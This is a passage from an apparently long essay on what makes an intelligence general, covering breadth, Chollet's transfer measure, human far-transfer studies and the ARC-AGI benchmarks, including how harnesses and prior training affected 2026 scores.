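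One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence *is*. This seems right, but the number of conversations still matters to anyone who uses breadth as evidence of intelligence. No real system could store that many answers, so one with that much breadth must work most of them out from something far more compact. Breadth would then be a good sign of general intelligence, though the compact machinery behind it would be what made the intelligence general, much as Descartes thought.

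Someone who defends breadth as the criterion itself can reply that breadth was only supposed to distinguish general intelligences from narrow ones, whereas Block asks whether the machine is intelligent at all. On this view, Block's machine has breadth but isn't a general intelligence, because it isn't intelligent. An encyclopedia likewise covers more subjects than any professor without being intelligent.

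This reply is fair, but the defender still needs a separate account of intelligence. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, object that if only function counts, a large enough lookup table qualifies as intelligent and the word is no longer useful. Block suggests that what his machine lacks may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, though he doesn't claim to know. If he is right, the defender has to include learning in the definition of "intelligence", even after leaving it out of the definition of "general".

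### A switchboard of specialists

A more realistic system would consist of a million narrow programs, each expert at one job, and a dispatcher that sends each request to the right program. It would resemble MIRI's Kludge AI, except that it would be good at everything it does and have far more parts.

The dispatcher alone is not a general intelligence. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly without needing to understand chess. But the system made up of Jones and both grandmasters does contain grandmaster-level chess ability, and we could say the same of the switchboard and its programs. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules, and observe that the human brain has specialized modules too. They acknowledge that a model then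 seems more intelligent whenever someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Still, being made of specialists cannot by itself disqualify the switchboard from general intelligence, because the same rule would disqualify humans.

Unlike the brain's connected modules, the million programs never exchange anything, which becomes a problem when a request needs more than one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that complex tasks rarely use only one ability. Understanding a film, for example, takes hearing, sight and working memory. A million programs form about 500 billion pairs, so nobody could write a separate program for each pair, let alone for larger combinations. The alternative is a dispatcher that breaks a request into parts, passes results from one program to the next and detects conflicts between them. A dispatcher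 that could do this for any request would have much of the ability we expect of a general intelligence.

A defender of breadth can therefore deny that the plain switchboard is broad, because most human work mixes kinds of task and the switchboard fails at such mixtures. This reply is better than the one about Block's machine because it relies only on what the system can do.

A list of tasks doesn't cover a request that is entirely new. Morris and colleagues hold that developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use, so their general column requires the ability to learn new skills. A defender of breadth could count learning as one more task on the list, but unlike "translate a letter", which covers one kind of work, "learn whatever you are asked to learn" covers everything the list leaves out. Breadth would then include at least one of the other criteria and no longer be an alternative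 to them.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, raises a different objection to breadth. In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to a correlation Charles Spearman reported in 1904, in which people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. It has never meant the number of things a person can do. By this standard the switchboard looks like the opposite of general, because improving its chess program does not improve its French.

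The correlation describes a population, though, so a single switchboard can't show it. Krakauer looked for it across 19 language models and five benchmarks, and found that one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40–60% typical of human tests. He notes that newer models tend to be better at everything and that developers train them on overlapping data, so the factor need not reflect a shared mechanism. Switchboards from companies with different budgets would probably produce a similar result, since the richer companies could afford better programs of every kind. We therefore can't infer from the correlation whether a system has one broad ability or a large collection of separate ones.

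### Counting tasks

All these arguments refer to how many tasks a system can do, but that number depends on how we divide up the tasks, and nothing about the system determines which division is correct. A system that only translates between any two of a hundred languages covers 1% of a list of a hundred tasks if "translation" is one entry. If we split that entry into a separate task for each direction between each pair of languages, it becomes 9,900 tasks. With the other 99 entries unchanged, the same system covers 99% of the new list.

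Factor analysis offers a principled way to divide tasks, since it groups those whose scores are correlated. But the data behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model describe differences among people, and machine abilities can divide differently. GPT-5, for example, transcribed speech perfectly but scored zero on the group of skills that includes hearing rhymes. Researchers who use the model also have to choose which abilities to include. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* summarizes a table by the psychologist Kevin McGrew that has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs.

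Other experts have drawn up different lists. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, written for the OECD, proposes fourteen abilities. Burnell and colleagues also propose ten, but they have separate entries for attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), and none for mathematics. They treat speed as a separate measure because it depends partly on hardware.

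Such choices can change a score considerably. With the same test results, GPT-5's total falls from 57% to 47% if we merge general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one domain of school learning and weight the resulting eight domains equally. If we instead merge the three memory domains, it rises to 65%. Both groupings are defensible. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are one option among many, and that their sample questions are in English and not culturally neutral.

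Some comparisons hold despite these problems. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no merging or reweighting of those domains could put GPT-4 ahead. But total scores change with how the domains are grouped and weighted, and so can the ranking of systems with different strengths. For example, whether a model strong in mathematics is broader than one strong in memory depends on how many entries each subject has on the list.

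Morris and colleagues think it is impossible to list everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do, and propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers can show that a system falls short of a level by finding things that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. If determined testers keep looking and find only obscure failures, the system passes for practical purposes. The number of tasks then matters much less, although someone still has to decide which failures are obscure. This approach also tests more than breadth, because a system can pass only by doing well on tasks that its developers had no chance to prepare it for.

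## Transfer: doing well on tasks nobody prepared the system for

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet built a theory of intelligence around tasks that developers could not prepare a system for. He argued that a high score on a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise the score with built-in knowledge or training data. Chess programmers, for example, write what human masters know into an engine. With enough training data, a program can do well at many tasks just by finding the stored example most like the current one, but it is useless at anything its examples do not cover. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, warns that unlimited knowledge or data "masks a system's own generalization power".

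Developers have since found a subtler way to prepare models for a test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the foundation's third set of tests, describes the method. A model invents tasks like those in the test and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model has seen tasks similar to almost any in the domain, so it has little need to adapt. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of the foundation's 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples.

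### Grades of generalization

Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from those a system has already encountered. Chollet grades it by how much they differ. Local generalization covers new cases of a known task, as when a program trained on many photographs of cats and dogs labels a new one. Broad generalization covers a wide family of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee. A household robot would need it to make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. In 2019, Chollet thought that only living things had shown it.

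A task can be new to a system without being new to the person who built it. Suppose a developer knows that a test will include a certain card game and writes a strategy for it into the program. The program plays its first hand during the test, but it isn't adapting to anything. Chollet therefore asks for tasks that neither the system nor its developer has met. Block's machine doesn't show the kind of generalization Chollet wants, because its programmers anticipated every conversation it could have.

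### Chollet's formula

In the formal version, a system first goes through a "curriculum", a sequence of examples and feedback for one task. From this it produces a program for doing the task, and the program then takes the test. Without most of its subscripts, the formula for intelligence is:

I = the average, over tasks in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)

The scope is the set of tasks that count, so setting it again means choosing among all possible, all human and all important tasks. The weight ω is the value the tester places on a task, and θ is the level of skill the task requires. The sum covers every curriculum C that brings the system up to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum.

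The other three terms refer to the solution, meaning the shortest program that can do the task at level θ. GD, the generalization difficulty, is the fraction of the solution left unexplained by the shortest program that gets every training example right. It is near 0 if fitting the examples is enough to pass the test, and near 1 if fitting them reveals little of the solution. P, for priors, is the fraction of the solution that the system contains before training. E, for experience, measures how much of the solution the new data at each training step adds to what the system already has, again as a fraction of the whole. Data that is irrelevant or already absorbed adds nothing.

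Suppose two systems reach the same score on a task, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. For simplicity, each has a single curriculum, and ω and θ are both 1, so the formula reduces to GD / (P + E). The third system in the table had the whole solution built in and learned nothing from its ten examples. The numbers are invented.

| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Preprogrammed system |
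|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10 | 10 million | 10 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |
| Intelligence on this task | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The slow learner scores lower for two reasons. Ten million examples cover so much of the task that a program fitting them has almost solved it, so the generalization difficulty is small. The system also fails to take in much of what it sees, and the information it missed counts as new each time it reappears, so experience can exceed 1. The number of examples doesn't matter in itself. If the ten million were copies of the same ten, and a system had mastered the task after the first ten, the rest would add nothing to its experience.

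The last column shows a problem with the formula. It weights priors and experience equally, so a system that was built with the answer scores as well as one that worked it out. Averaging over a scope with many tasks helps, because the preprogrammed system would score zero on the others unless its programmer had foreseen those too. The formula therefore depends on the separate requirement that the developer did not know the tasks.

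As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can compute the formula exactly, and its result depends on the programming language. It also ignores how much computation a system uses, so one that thinks for a year scores the same as one that thinks for a minute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to it. This broader doubt matters less here, because someone could reject Chollet's definition of intelligence and still think that this efficiency is what makes an intelligence general.

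### Whether practice carries over in people

Psychologists have looked for transfer in people for more than a century and have found much less than most teachers would expect. This casts some doubt on the idea that transfer is what makes people general.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practice marking every word on a page that contained both e and s, and tested them before and after on similar marking tasks. In a companion experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved less at judging other shapes than at judging rectangles, and some did not improve on other shapes at all. Thorndike and Woodworth found no sign of a general power of observation that practice could strengthen, and concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the two have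 "identical elements". For instance, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimeters looks like can compare a circle with it, and someone who notices a habit of guessing too low can correct for it with any shape.

Psychologists now distinguish near transfer, between closely related domains such as algebra and geometry, from far transfer, between domains with little in common, such as algebra and Chinese. Barnett and Ceci thought this distinction too crude. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), they blamed a century of disagreement on researchers comparing "apples and oranges", and proposed nine dimensions along which transfer can be near or far. Three concern what transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of improvement expected, and whether people must realize for themselves that the skill applies. The other six concern how the setting changes: the subject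 matter, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, whether people work alone or with others, and the form of the task, such as writing or handling objects. When a student uses a formula from school at work ten years later, the transfer is near in subject matter but far in time, place and purpose. Barnett and Ceci concluded that it is a mistake to look for a single number to measure far transfer.

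Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments on whether training in chess, music or working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and use it over a short time) improves children's thinking and schoolwork. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of mental ability, but that could be because people with higher ability are more likely to take up chess. To test whether the training itself helps, experimenters train some children and compare them with a control group. A passive control group carries on as usual. An active control group does some other new activity, so that its members also feel the excitement of novelty and expect to improve.

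The table gives average benefits in standard deviations, where 0.1 equals 1.5 points on an IQ scale. The last column comes from Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive Training* (2022), which also corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

| Training | All studies | Passive controls | Active controls | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
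| Chess | 0.34 | not given | 0.10 (one study) | 0.01 |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The benefits nearly vanish when the comparison is fair. The chess figures are the least certain, since even the last one is based on only three samples. Training does improve the skill it targets, as children who practiced working-memory tasks beat active controls on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations. Gobet and Sala also combined 14 meta-analyses, which covered nearly 22,000 participants, including adults, and other kinds of training such as video games. Far transfer averaged 0.12 before the corrections and 0.00 after.

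*Training Willpower* is a less negative review, in which four of 16 meta-analyses of cognitive training reported significant far transfer. But it classes some fairly close transfer as far, such as when people who practice memory tasks improve on a test of resisting distraction.

Gobet and Sala reply to Barnett and Ceci that if some kinds of training transferred and others did not, the results should vary more than chance alone would produce, and they found almost no such variation. This is good evidence about the programs they pooled but weaker evidence about transfer in general, because those programs cover only a small part of Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions. Most of the programs have people practice an activity and then test their mental ability or school subjects, rather than teaching them a principle and checking whether they use it elsewhere.

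### Whether rare far transfer defeats the criterion

These results suggest an objection to using transfer as the criterion of generality. Humans are the standard example of a general intelligence, yet learning chess does little or nothing for their mathematics, and every other kind of training that researchers have tested properly has similarly little effect on unrelated skills. If far transfer is nearly absent in humans, it cannot be what makes them general. Sala and Gobet's account of expertise strengthens the objection. They hold that a chess master relies largely on tens of thousands of memorized patterns of pieces, which are no use outside chess. If so, a person with many skills begins to look like the switchboard of specialists.

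The usual reply is that people carry over their ability to learn, not the skill they have trained. A chess player who takes up plumbing gets no help from chess, but can learn plumbing from a few months of lessons and practice. Chollet's measure concerns how efficiently a system gains a new skill, and it doesn't require an old skill to help with the new one. Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that they had measured only people's performance on the second task, and that practice on one task might help people improve faster at another even if they started out no better at it. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, a chapter on education, describes school administrators who similarly hoped that good schooling would prepare children to go on learning after they left.

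This reply answers the objection, but it changes what "transfer" means. The criterion is now whether a system can take on an unfamiliar task with little help and little data, rather than whether practice in one domain improves performance in another. That brings it close to the criterion of continued learning. The training studies also count against the more hopeful idea that practice strengthens the ability to learn. Many of them tested fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and found that it barely improved. People seem to have most of their learning ability before the training begins.

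The training studies are also limited as evidence about human generality because they measure only the change that training produces. A child in the control group can listen to a minute of instructions and then attempt a reasoning test unlike anything the child has done before. That already takes a great deal of transfer from language, earlier puzzles and years of looking at shapes. Both groups can do this, so the shared ability cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average score from the other's. An effect of zero means that the training, such as fifty hours of music, added nothing to an ability both groups already had.

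Schooling provides the best evidence that such abilities can change. In 2018, the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows* reported that Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob had combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points. The estimate depends on the method. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives 5.23 points for children who started school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. According to the paper, the last effect is doubtful, but the evidence on basic education is strong because it comes from natural experiments. In Norway, for instance, the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different areas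 made the change at different times, more or less at random. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study that compared over 100,000 young men from these areas and found a benefit of 3.7 points per year.

This effect is much larger than that of chess or music lessons, but it is only modest support for far transfer. A year of school is long and covers many subjects, including some, such as vocabulary and arithmetic, that are close to what IQ tests ask for. The comparison group often had a job or no occupation, so it was nothing like an active control group. The result also leaves open whether pupils just become better at taking tests, as Medical Xpress (2018) noted. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that schools mainly teach specific knowledge, though this might help reasoning indirectly by giving people better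 strategies. Ritchie and two other colleagues had tested whether education raises general ability in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, and their data fitted direct effects on particular skills better.

Human reasoning depends on domain knowledge more than *ARC-AGI-3* allows. In a common contrast between people and machines, the paper holds that AI models reason well only in domains that they know a lot about and where a program can check the answers exactly, whereas human reasoning is "*not* bound by domain knowledge". But a chess master's reasoning about chess depends heavily on knowledge of chess, and little of that knowledge helps elsewhere. People can start reasoning in a domain they know almost nothing about, but they usually do it badly at first.

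### Transfer in a model with a known history

A basic weakness of experiments on people is that researchers don't know everything a participant has already learned. They can control every example a small model sees if they train it from scratch. Gangloff and Hůla (2026) did this with puzzles like Sudoku in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*.

Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid with some cells blank, and every row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6 once each. Each "world" adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule forbids equal numbers a knight's move apart. Another requires each number in one row to be a fixed amount higher than the number in the same column of a second row, wrapping from 6 back to 1. Gangloff and Hůla trained models on 500 worlds with 2,000 puzzles each. Some models received a short symbolic description of the extra rules with each puzzle,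 some received two solved puzzles from the same world, and some received neither and had to guess the rules from the filled cells.

They then tested the models on increasingly unfamiliar puzzles. In the middle row of the table, the test worlds combine rules from two groups that never appeared together in training. In the last two rows, the test worlds contain a link between two columns that was absent from training. Training included either other column links or none at all, though the parts of the new rule appeared separately in other rules. The figures are percentages of grids completed without error.

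| What is new in the test | No rule information | Description | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| The pairing of rules from separate groups | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| One rule, with related rules in training | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| One rule, with no related rules in training | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

On familiar rules, the descriptions worked slightly better than the examples. On a rule unrelated to any in training, a correct description left the model 17.5 points below a model given no information about the rules. Gangloff and Hůla think that a model always given the rules never has to work them out from the grid, so it can't do so when it meets a description it cannot interpret. They tested this by blanking out the description for half of the training puzzles. Accuracy on the unfamiliar rule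 rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, while accuracy on new combinations of familiar rules fell by only one or two points.

A single score for "new puzzles" would have hidden all of this. A tester who tried only new combinations would have scored the model with descriptions at 98.5% and might have concluded that it understood the rules. But the study tested only one model design, with about a million weights, and no language models. All the rules belong to one family of grid puzzles that the researchers designed themselves, so even the hardest test is a long way from extreme generalization.

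As Thorndike and Woodworth found in people, transfer depended on what the old and new tasks had in common, but the models also needed to have seen those common elements in combination. When Gangloff and Hůla added training worlds with other column links, accuracy on the same test puzzles rose by 44 points with descriptions and by 26 with examples. On Chollet's measure, much of that improvement would be credited to the extra training rather than to intelligence, because the added worlds left less of the solution for the model to work out.

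## The ARC-AGI tests and what passing them shows

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his theory in 2019. The series that grew out of these puzzles is the main attempt to measure transfer in AI systems. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Each version consists of tasks that ordinary people can do without special training but that the best AI models of the time mostly could not. By December 2026, AI systems had scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the dispute is now about what a high score means.

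### From puzzles to games

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grids might show green outlines on a black background, and the second grids might be the same except that yellow fills every closed outline. The test-taker would then fill the closed outlines on the new grid with yellow and leave those with gaps unchanged. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

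Knowing a lot is not supposed to help with ARC-AGI puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second version, every puzzle is unique and requires only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, with no language or facts about the world. The second version has the same format as the first but requires more reasoning, often with several rules applied in sequence, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize tested these puzzles on more than 400 untrained people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's contest, concludes from this study that people can solve all the puzzles with no prior training.

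In both earlier versions, the test-taker gets all the evidence at the start and knows what to do with it. ARC-AGI-3 provides neither advantage. It consists of 135 small, turn-based video games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells with a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Players have to find out what the keys do by pressing them, and nothing explains how to win. The standard prompt for AI models says "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and then explains only how to reply.

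ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game with a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top left corner. One key turns the container and another dips it. The direction the container faces determines which side gets painted, so to reproduce the target, the player has to turn the container the right way before dipping it. Claude Opus 4.7 had seen what both keys did by its sixth move, but it never put the two facts together, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for one about the physics of sand.

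*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, modeling how the game works, setting a goal, and planning. "Setting" is a generous word here, because the designer has already fixed the goal and the player only has to infer it. (Whether setting goals is part of intelligence at all is a separate question.)

To check that people could play the games, ARC Prize had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. They had no instructions, only one attempt at each game, and about 20 minutes to finish it. Ten people tried each game that made it into the test, and at least two of them had to complete every level for it to qualify. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

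ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of humans as a group, but a game could qualify even if eight of its ten players failed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A system that scores 100% therefore scores much higher than a typical person does on a first attempt.

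### How the scoring works

Most tests would record only whether the player won. ARC-AGI-3 also counts the player's actions, because blind trial and error uses many of them and a player who has understood the game needs few. For each level that an AI completes, the score is:

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. (The printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 1.32, but the paper's text says that level scores stop at 115%.)

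Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. An AI that takes 10 scores 100%. One that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, because squaring the ratio penalizes wasted actions more steeply. One that takes 8 would score 156%, which the cap reduces to 115%. The official test stops an AI at five times the human median, where finishing the level would earn only 4%.

Later levels count for more because the first is a kind of tutorial. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A score of 25% on the third level adds 3/15 × 25%, or five percentage points, to the game's score. An AI that completes only the first three levels cannot score above 6/15, or 40%, however efficiently it plays them. The final score is the average over all the games. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

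### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 harder ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual contest. It now reports two scores for some models, depending on the harness. The standard harness is the same minimal software for every model. With it, a model must write anything it will need later in its visible replies. ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing memory. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarize the conversation when it gets long.

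| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models ARC Prize tested at the launch. Progress was slow through the spring and then very fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, about four times the previous record. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

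*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on December 4. They included GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already covered in November. They also included the results of the contest, in which entrants have to publish their systems and run them offline. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

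### Efficient learning

The simplest explanation for these scores is that models have become good at learning unfamiliar tasks. The private games have little in common with the public ones, and ARC Prize also tried to make every game different from the rest. To check for similarity, it looked for a single program that could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games were probably too similar.

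With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even after the systems began to win. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

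In one game it failed in the spring, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter, but the second required the real rule, and the model never recovered. A system that completes almost every level of almost every game can't be relying on this kind of luck, because later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones.

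But Astra was efficient only in its use of actions. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses. Neither the ARC-AGI-3 score nor Chollet's formula includes this cost. Chollet's formula does account for how much of the solution a system had before the test began, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken during the game.

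### What the models had seen before

A model could also do well because its training included similar tasks. ARC Prize found a sign of this in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model received each grid as an array of numbers, and the prompt did not mention the test or explain which number stood for which color. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. These assignments are arbitrary, so the model had very probably learned them from ARC-AGI material during training.

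*ARC-AGI-3* takes this as part of the evidence that leading models had trained, "either incidentally or intentionally", on enough similar puzzles to need little adaptation. The clue shows only that the model had encountered such puzzles in training, not how many or how much they helped, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle. The official puzzles were also private, so the model is unlikely to have memorized their answers.

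We can't simply extend the suspicion to ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize designed with this problem in mind. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also kept mistaking unfamiliar games for Tetris, Pong, Breakout and other old ones, and wasted actions on the wrong rules, which suggests that their training had not prepared them for these games.

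Models from the autumn could be different, because the format has been public since the previews in 2025 and a developer could have trained a model on thousands of invented games. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out for Astra without knowing what it was trained on, which Gangloff and Hůla knew for their puzzle models.

Comparing a model's action count with the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules would also help show whether the model knew similar games beforehand. ARC Prize has an estimate of this minimum for each level, and the gap between it and the best human first attempt shows roughly how much exploring a newcomer has to do. A model that regularly came close to the minimum on games it had never seen would probably have known something very like them already. ARC Prize's published analysis compares Astra with the median person, whom a model could beat either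 through such prior knowledge or by exploring efficiently.

### Which system took the test

The same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, which raises a different problem. OpenAI had investigated the cause in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much output.

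Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning set to "none", far above its best score with the standard harness. Astra presumably had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the benefit may have come from keeping a better record of the game. Constantin also criticizes the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses.

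The criticism is right, but the title overstates it. With the standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. With reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. The model made a large difference under both conditions, and so did the harness.

Neither score describes the model alone, because a model can't play without a harness. A harness that preserves reasoning is closer to the conditions under which people took the test, since they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness by deciding what to write down. That is a reasonable requirement, and a common harness is also the best way to compare models from different companies.

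A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge, which is a more serious problem for a test of transfer. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness and no change to their weights, models from July scored between 95% and 99% on the public games. The team reran games with low scores using a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Public games are weak evidence in any case, because software that only replays recorded human moves can score 100% on them.

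According to The Decoder, Chollet considers it fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark." This rule fits his theory, since a custom harness brings in its developer's knowledge of the test. The rule is hard to apply to a method like Zeng and colleagues', which is close to ordinary scientific practice and could be useful far beyond these games. The line between general settings and custom harnesses also shifts as models improve. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own simulators, search programs and planners for each game, which is much of what harness designers had asked earlier models to do.

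The contest entries show the same mixture of learning and preparation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open model on a single graphics processor. The agent did learn each game during the test, but only through its context and its own files, where it kept confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable pieces of code. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, not to any one component. Because those choices were made for this contest, some of the credit for transfer belongs to the engineer.

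The evidence best supports a fairly limited conclusion, that leading models with an ordinary memory can now learn small, unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. How far this ability extends is unclear. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and says that Astra's result is not AGI. On Chollet's scale, this looks like broad generalization within a family of related tasks, and we can't tell from the scores whether it is extreme generalization.

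### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe the test's subject as open-ended innovation.

This aim implies a limit on all three earlier versions. Their designers already knew the rule behind each puzzle or the way to win each game, so a test-taker could only rediscover it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People can learn to invent things, so by this definition the earlier tests covered only part of AGI.

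ARC Prize has always described the ARC-AGI series as a measure of whatever gap remains between AI and people, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI. That is a reply to critics who may accuse it of moving the goalposts, but it also makes the series less useful as a criterion for AGI. Although failing a test shows that a system lacks something people have, passing shows only that any remaining difference lies outside what that test measures.

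Inventing something is also harder to score than finding a hidden rule. Faisal says that the organizers compare the abilities measured by ARC-AGI-3 with those behind the year's AI proofs in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Those proofs needed ideas that nobody had written down, but mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely, and a proof is either valid or not. If ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas for problems with no answer fixed in advance, its designers will need another way to tell good ideas from merely new ones.

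## Learning new skills without retraining

GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game while playing it, but its weights did not change. If it plays one of those games again next month, it will have to work out the rules from scratch unless somebody has saved its notes. A person would usually remember at least some of the game. Some critics see this difference as the main reason today's models fall short of general intelligence.

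### Four ways to gain a skill

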